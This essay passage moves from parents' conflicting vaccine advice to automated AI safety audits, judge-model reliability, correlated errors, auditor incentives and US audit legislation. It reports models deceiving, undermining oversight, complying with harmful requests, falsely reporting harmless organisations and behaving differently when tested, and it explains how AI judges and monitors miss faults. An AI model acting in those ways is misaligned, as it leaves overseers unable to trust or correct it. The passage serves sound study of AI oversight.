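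One newer effort, the Vaccine Integrity Project, publishes its search methods and details of its evidence reviews so that others can see how it reached its conclusions. Few parents will read them, but a doctor or journalist on either side could.

The belief formula shows why contradictory recommendations can leave parents disagreeing more. Suppose a parent is 70% sure that a vaccine would benefit their child. The pediatricians' academy recommends it and the CDC does not. An accurate body would endorse 90% of beneficial vaccines and 10% of the others. A CDC hostile to vaccines would endorse 20% of the beneficial ones and 10% of the others, while an academy beholden to drug companies would endorse 95% of the beneficial ones and 80% of the others.

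| What the parent thinks of the two bodies | Belief that the vaccine is beneficial, after both verdicts |
|---|---|
| Both are accurate | 70% |
| The academy is accurate and the CDC is hostile to vaccines | about 95% |
| The CDC is accurate and the academy would endorse almost anything | about 24% |

A parent who trusts both equally learns nothing, because the verdicts cancel out. The other two parents end up 71 points apart. The real dispute over COVID-19 vaccines is milder than this example, because one side says "ask your doctor" rather than "no".

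KFF found that many parents in 2025 were unsure whether COVID-19 vaccines were recommended for healthy children. Distrust of one body can also spread to others. State health departments are now more trusted than the CDC, but in the Harvard poll trust in them fell from 80% to 66% in a year, and trust in local departments fell from 82% to 70%. Some people may have stopped distinguishing between levels of government, or may have concluded from the public quarrel that nobody knows the answer.

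Czech research suggests that this second reaction can reduce vaccination. In 2021 Vojtěch Bartoš and colleagues surveyed 9,650 Czech doctors and found that 90% trusted the COVID-19 vaccines. When they asked a representative sample of 2,101 members of the public to guess that figure, the most common answer was 50%. Telling some of these people the true figure raised vaccination by about 4 percentage points, and the difference lasted for the nine months of the study. News coverage that gives each side a spokesperson may make a profession look evenly divided even when most of its members agree.

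The same message might have less effect in the United States, because the Czech doctors' views were easy to summarise in a single number and Czech politics is less sharply split over vaccines than American politics. American medical societies could still copy the approach by reporting how many pediatricians follow the academy's schedule, without addressing which party a parent should believe.

In practice, the pediatrician will settle the matter for many families. A doctor who follows the academy's schedule can bring its advice to parents who have never heard of the academy or would distrust it if they had. But in May 2026, 22% of parents told KFF that they had at some time skipped or delayed a recommended childhood vaccine other than those for flu and COVID-19, compared with about one in six in a survey the previous summer. The later poll alone has a margin of error of 5 points, so it is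 too early to say that the share has risen.

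## AI systems that audit other AI systems

Parents who distrust the CDC can still ask their own doctor, but hardly anyone has a comparable adviser on whether a new AI system is safe to release. The companies that build these systems increasingly use other AI systems to check them for dangerous behaviour. In an *automated audit*, one AI model tests another by conversing with it, and a third model scores the conversations. A company can examine far more conversations this way than its staff could read. But the verdict that a model is safe to release may then depend on another model built by the same company.

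### How an automated audit works

In October 2025 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, released a free auditing tool called Petri. Anthropic describes a process with four main steps:

1. A researcher writes an instruction in ordinary language, for example to find out whether a model will lie to hide a mistake.
2. An auditor model invents a realistic situation and exchanges many messages with the model under test.
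3. A judge model reads the transcript and scores it for deception, flattery and other faults.
4. Petri picks out the most worrying transcripts for people to read.

Anthropic's researchers tried 111 such instructions on 14 leading models. According to the technical post *Petri*, the tool drew out deception, attempts to undermine human oversight and cooperation with harmful requests. Some models also tried to report an organisation for conduct that was plainly harmless in the scenario, such as dumping clean water into the sea. A score can't show such odd behaviour, which is one reason for people to read transcripts. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every new Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

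The process depends on the judge model scoring conversations roughly as people would. Anthropic measured this for Bloom, a related tool it released in December 2025. Its researchers scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 matched the human scores most closely, with a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 means that the model and the researchers ranked the transcripts in the same order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came second with 0.75.

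With only 40 transcripts, the best judge's true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.74 to 0.93. Picking the best of 11 judges on the same transcripts also slightly inflates that judge's measured figure.

An AI judge can rank transcripts in the same order as people do and still score them too leniently. Suppose people score four transcripts 2, 4, 6 and 8 out of 10 for deception, and the judge scores them 1, 2, 3 and 4. The rank correlation is 1, but if any score above 5 counts as a fault, people have found two faults and the judge none. Such a judge can be good at choosing which transcripts people should read first, but too lenient to decide whether a model passes.

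### Who checks the auditing model?

If an AI judge can be wrong, someone has to check it, and the checker can be wrong too. This regress has no perfect end, but people can reduce the problem by checking the judge in ways that don't rely on its own verdicts.

People need to read a random sample of the transcripts that an AI judge clears, as well as those it flags, because the flagged ones can reveal false alarms but not the faults the judge missed. Suppose a judge clears 1,500 transcripts, and people read a random 100 of them and find no faults. If 3% of the cleared transcripts were faulty, a sample of 100 would contain no faults only about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The readers can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 3%, but the judge could still have missed faults in up to about 45 transcripts.

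If an auditor read about 300 randomly chosen transcripts and found no bad behaviour, the upper limit on its rate would fall to about 1%, with 95% confidence. An election audit looks for errors large enough to change the winner, but an AI auditor may be looking for one disastrous act in 100,000 conversations, which random reading will almost never find. Models can also sometimes detect when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a simulated conversation is weaker evidence than the same behaviour in real use.

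Another check is to plant a fault and see whether the auditor finds it. In early 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams of people, who didn't know the objective, to investigate. Three teams found it. The fourth team, which could talk to the model but had no access to its training data or inner workings, did not.

Anthropic later gave the same problem to an AI investigator, which found the objective in about 13% of attempts. When a second AI system combined the findings of many investigations, the success rate rose to 42%. Today's models would probably do better. Planted faults give an auditor a test with a known answer, but they don't show how often it would find a fault that nobody had thought to plant.

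### When two auditors make the same mistake

Adding a second auditing model seems like an obvious remedy. If two auditors each miss 10% of faults and their errors are independent, they jointly miss only 1% (0.10 × 0.10). If they make identical errors, they jointly miss 10%, and the second auditor has added nothing. For cases in between, let m be the share of faults each auditor misses and r the correlation between their errors:

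share missed by both = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

| Correlation between the auditors' errors | Faults that both miss, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 10 |
| 0.3 | 37 |
| 0.5 | 55 |
| 1 (identical) | 100 |

Even a modest correlation of 0.3 between two auditors' misses nearly quadruples the number of faults they both miss. Adding more auditors may not help. Suppose no current model can detect 5% of faults, and each auditor misses about another 5% at random. Two auditors would both miss about 5.3% of all faults, and a hundred would still miss 5%.

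Real models do share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had chosen among the wrong answers at random, they would have agreed much less often (a third of the time on a question with four options). The more accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. This isn't surprising, because companies train their models on much of the same text, but it means that buying an auditor from a rival company doesn't guarantee independent errors.

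Models also tend to favour their own work. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), models judged summaries written by themselves, by other models and by people. GPT-4 and Llama 2 could often recognise their own summaries, and models that were better at this favoured their own more strongly. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that judge models also gave higher scores to other models whose mistakes resembled their own.

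Part of this preference may be deserved, since a strong model often does write the better answer. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen et al., 2025) makes this point, but it also reports that models favoured their own answers when those answers were wrong. These experiments used summaries and test questions, not safety audits. Still, a company that uses Claude to audit Claude, or GPT to audit GPT, should have to show that the same bias doesn't affect its results.

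In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's publicly available models to find problems their own tests might have missed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that Anthropic's testers concluded that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned with safety goals than Anthropic's own models, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more vulnerable to misuse. The praise for o3 is persuasive because Anthropic had no commercial motive to give it.

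A rival's audit therefore guards against biased motives more than against blind spots that both systems share. It also requires two competitors to cooperate, and the public may suspect that they agreed to judge each other leniently.

Anthropic has since given Petri away. *Automated alignment evaluations have a place when used* quotes the tool's documentation, which describes it as a collaboration between Meridian Labs and a team at Britain's AI Security Institute, based on Anthropic's original work. Anyone can run Petri on a publicly available model, so a sceptic can repeat a company's audit. This is less conclusive than rechecking a mathematical proof, because the auditor's conversations vary from run to run and the judge's scores are a matter of opinion. Outsiders can't test a model that the company hasn't released.

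### Auditors who depend on the firms they audit

Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to please them. The best evidence on how this affects auditors' honesty comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where state rules required polluting plants to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

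About half the plants went on hiring their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers changed the arrangement in several ways:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in the air, when 59% actually did. Many of their readings fell just under the limit. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to falsely pass a plant, and the plants polluted less in response. Some auditors worked under both arrangements at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so incentives mattered more than character.

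These figures give a rough idea of how informative a certificate was. If auditors never failed a clean plant, they passed 93 plants in every 100, but only 41 of those were clean. A pass should therefore have raised someone's belief that a plant was clean from 41% to 44%. If the new arrangement removed 80% of the 52 false passes and nothing else changed, about 51 plants would pass, and a certificate would raise that belief to about 80%.

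The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They also measured how trustworthy the auditors were, but not whether people living near the plants trusted them.

Gujarat's method would not transfer perfectly to AI. The state had hundreds of plants and many auditors, while only about five companies build the most advanced models, and few outsiders have the skills to audit them. An auditor assigned at random would soon audit the same companies again and might hope to work for one of them later. Regulators also have no instrument that directly measures how safe an AI model is.

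Repeat checks might be easier for AI models than for factories, though. A factory's emissions change from day to day, but a company can keep an exact copy of the model it submitted, and a second team can run the same tests on it.

### From company tests to government evaluators

Under a voluntary accord with the White House, six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that they also promised to form internal safety teams by that date and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place a month later. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish. Each company will hire its own auditor, the arrangement that worked so badly in Gujarat. A company's reputation might suffer if its auditor missed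 something serious, but the same was true in Gujarat.

Some outside evaluators avoid part of the problem. METR, a nonprofit that measures what advanced models can do, doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has used free computing credits from them. It still needs their permission to examine an unreleased model. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI gave it confidential information, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR disclosed this condition itself, but a reader could still reasonably wonder whether the same review would have changed a less favourable report.

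The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), founded by former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage, proposes how AI audits should be done but doesn't carry them out. It wants auditors to have much deeper access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage and colleagues, describes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they monitor the company continuously and could detect an attempt to deceive them. The levels would let auditors state how much confidence a verdict of "safe" deserves, much as a risk limit does for an election audit. The fourth team in Anthropic's experiment, which had only the conversations to work from, showed why access matters.

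Other proposals would have the government license private verifiers, which companies would have to use. Fathom (2026), an organisation that promotes this idea, praised the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, as the most complete federal framework yet for third-party verification. Competition between verifiers might produce better tests, but it might also reward the most lenient verifier unless someone other than the company chooses the verifier or the government checks the verifiers' work. Licensing doesn't end the regress, because the public then has to trust whoever grants the licences.

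In December 2026, Congress was considering three major bills on advanced AI. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. The bills differ in who would test the models.

| Arrangement | Who checks the model | What an unfavourable verdict could lead to |
|---|---|---|
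| A company's own tests | The company's staff and AI tools | Whatever the company decides |
| White House accord | An external auditor that the company hires | Voluntary changes by the company |
| METR and similar groups | Outside researchers whom the company admits | Public criticism |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | A government block, but no binding federal safety standards |
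| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Refusal of the approval needed for release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | A block by the commerce secretary |

The evaluators in the SAFE AI Act would test models before a company used them internally and again before release. They wouldn't have to please a company to win its business. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) similarly argues that because there are only about five leading companies, government testing could be faster and more independent than a private testing industry built from scratch. It also warns that a requirement to pass government tests is only as effective as the agency's staff and equipment allow.

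Government evaluators have a different weakness with a divided public, because they would answer to a commerce secretary whom the president appoints and can dismiss. After McEntarfer's firing, a Democrat might doubt that an evaluator could safely fail a model from a company the president favoured. A Republican could have the same doubt under a Democratic president. Private verifiers are more independent of the White House but less independent of the companies. Assigning verifiers at random and paying them centrally, as in Gujarat, could make them somewhat more independent of both, and Congress could add these requirements to either of the bills that rely on private organisations.

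Support from both parties would also make the auditors harder to dismiss as one side's tool. The original FRONTIER Act had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Obernolte, the leading Republican, has not formally joined the revised bill. By early December the SAFE AI Act was the only one of the three bills with sponsors from both parties, and only one of its sponsors was Republican. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

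The companies these laws would cover are trying to shape them. OpenAI endorsed required third-party reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and reflected the company's business interests. A company may sincerely want audits and still prefer a kind it finds acceptable, but people who distrust AI companies will have less confidence in auditors whose rules those companies helped write.

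In a September 2026 letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked the Senate's leaders for mandatory, independent audits, with standards set by the government rather than the companies. The signatories included Public Citizen, a progressive group, and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative one. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes existing laws in California, New York and Illinois on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for advanced AI. What companies report under these laws can give auditors something to check, but the reports themselves are not audits.

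### A verdict whose evidence is secret

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards, which are meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers. They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods, so outsiders have no way to check what is in effect a verdict that systems used by billions of people are not secure enough.

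Anthropic had published the details of earlier discoveries. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two new attacks, one on a proposed signature scheme called HAWK and the other on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any system in use, so publishing them put nobody at risk. The December weaknesses do affect algorithms in use, and an attacker could learn from a full explanation. Companies may therefore have the best reason not to explain the verdicts that matter most to the public.

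Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had partly confirmed the news two days before the statement. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use. The agency had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Its confirmation is a real second check if British mathematicians repeated the analysis, but it is closer to the case of two auditors with identical errors if they mostly relied on the Americans.

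The two companies' agreement has a similar limit. They made their discoveries separately, which is good evidence that the weaknesses are real. But they wrote one statement, after consulting the US government closely about what to disclose and when, so it counts as one account of the danger, not two. Both companies also benefit when people think their models are powerful.

The companies' actions are stronger evidence than their statements. Each is moving its own systems to the newer standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than it had planned. A company that had invented the danger for publicity would have little reason to take on that expense. Britain's agency kept its existing deadline of 2030 for the most important systems. This is consistent with the verdict, since Whitehouse also stressed that there was no immediate threat, but a reader could easily have mistaken the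 different responses for a disagreement.

On the Monday of that week, Anthropic had announced a separate, theoretical attack on the newer standards, which independent cryptographers considered impractical. On the Wednesday, the National Security Agency called for faster upgrades, while a joint statement by US agencies played down the immediate danger. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was. The price of Bitcoin fell sharply. Investors had to act on the verdict before anyone could show them the evidence, and some may just have been guessing how other investors would react.

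The companies could offer some proof without publishing their methods. *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog about the July discoveries, points out that a complete, practical attack is very easy to verify, because anyone can check whether it recovers secret keys. Outsiders could create a fresh key and challenge the company to break it. But this test would reveal which algorithm is weak, and it wouldn't work for attacks that are faster than earlier ones but still far too slow to carry out. For those, the post suggests computer-checked proofs, though experts would still have to confirm that the theorem states what the company claims.

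A panel of independent cryptographers with security clearances could examine such a proof in secret. Each camp would still need to trust someone on the panel. The committee that reviewed OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof also worked in private at first, but other researchers knew they would eventually see the proof. The companies could likewise promise to publish theirs on a set date, after most systems have switched.

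People can act on this verdict without believing it. Governments were already asking organisations to adopt the newer standards, so a network manager who gives the companies only a 30% chance of being right may still upgrade sooner. A verdict that a model is "safe to release" is different, because someone who wrongly accepts it bears the risk.

### Whom Americans trust to test AI

Most Americans want someone other than the developer to test AI. In a survey that Gallup published in September 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, 72% said independent experts should conduct safety tests, well above the shares for the government or the companies. In the same survey, 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if this slowed the technology down.

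The parties agree less about the government. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, taken while Trump was president, 54% of Republicans but 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. If this gap depends on which party holds the presidency, as the gap in trust in federal information does, it could reverse under a Democrat, and so could the parties' trust in any government evaluator. "Independent experts" may be popular partly because each respondent can imagine experts they like. Wisconsin's board of judges also began with broad support but later lost it.

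No published poll appears to measure whether people would accept an audit run by an AI. The nearest evidence, from AP-NORC's poll and Martel and colleagues' experiment, is discouraging, but neither covered the testing of AI systems. Respondents might also think better of a machine that works under experts than of one that decides alone.

Researchers could use a survey experiment to test whether people accept an AI auditor's verdict. They could tell participants that a particular company's model had passed or failed a safety audit, randomly varying whether an AI or human experts had carried it out and whether the company or a public fund had paid for it. They could then ask whether the company should be free to release the model. The most useful answers would come from people who had hoped for the opposite verdict.
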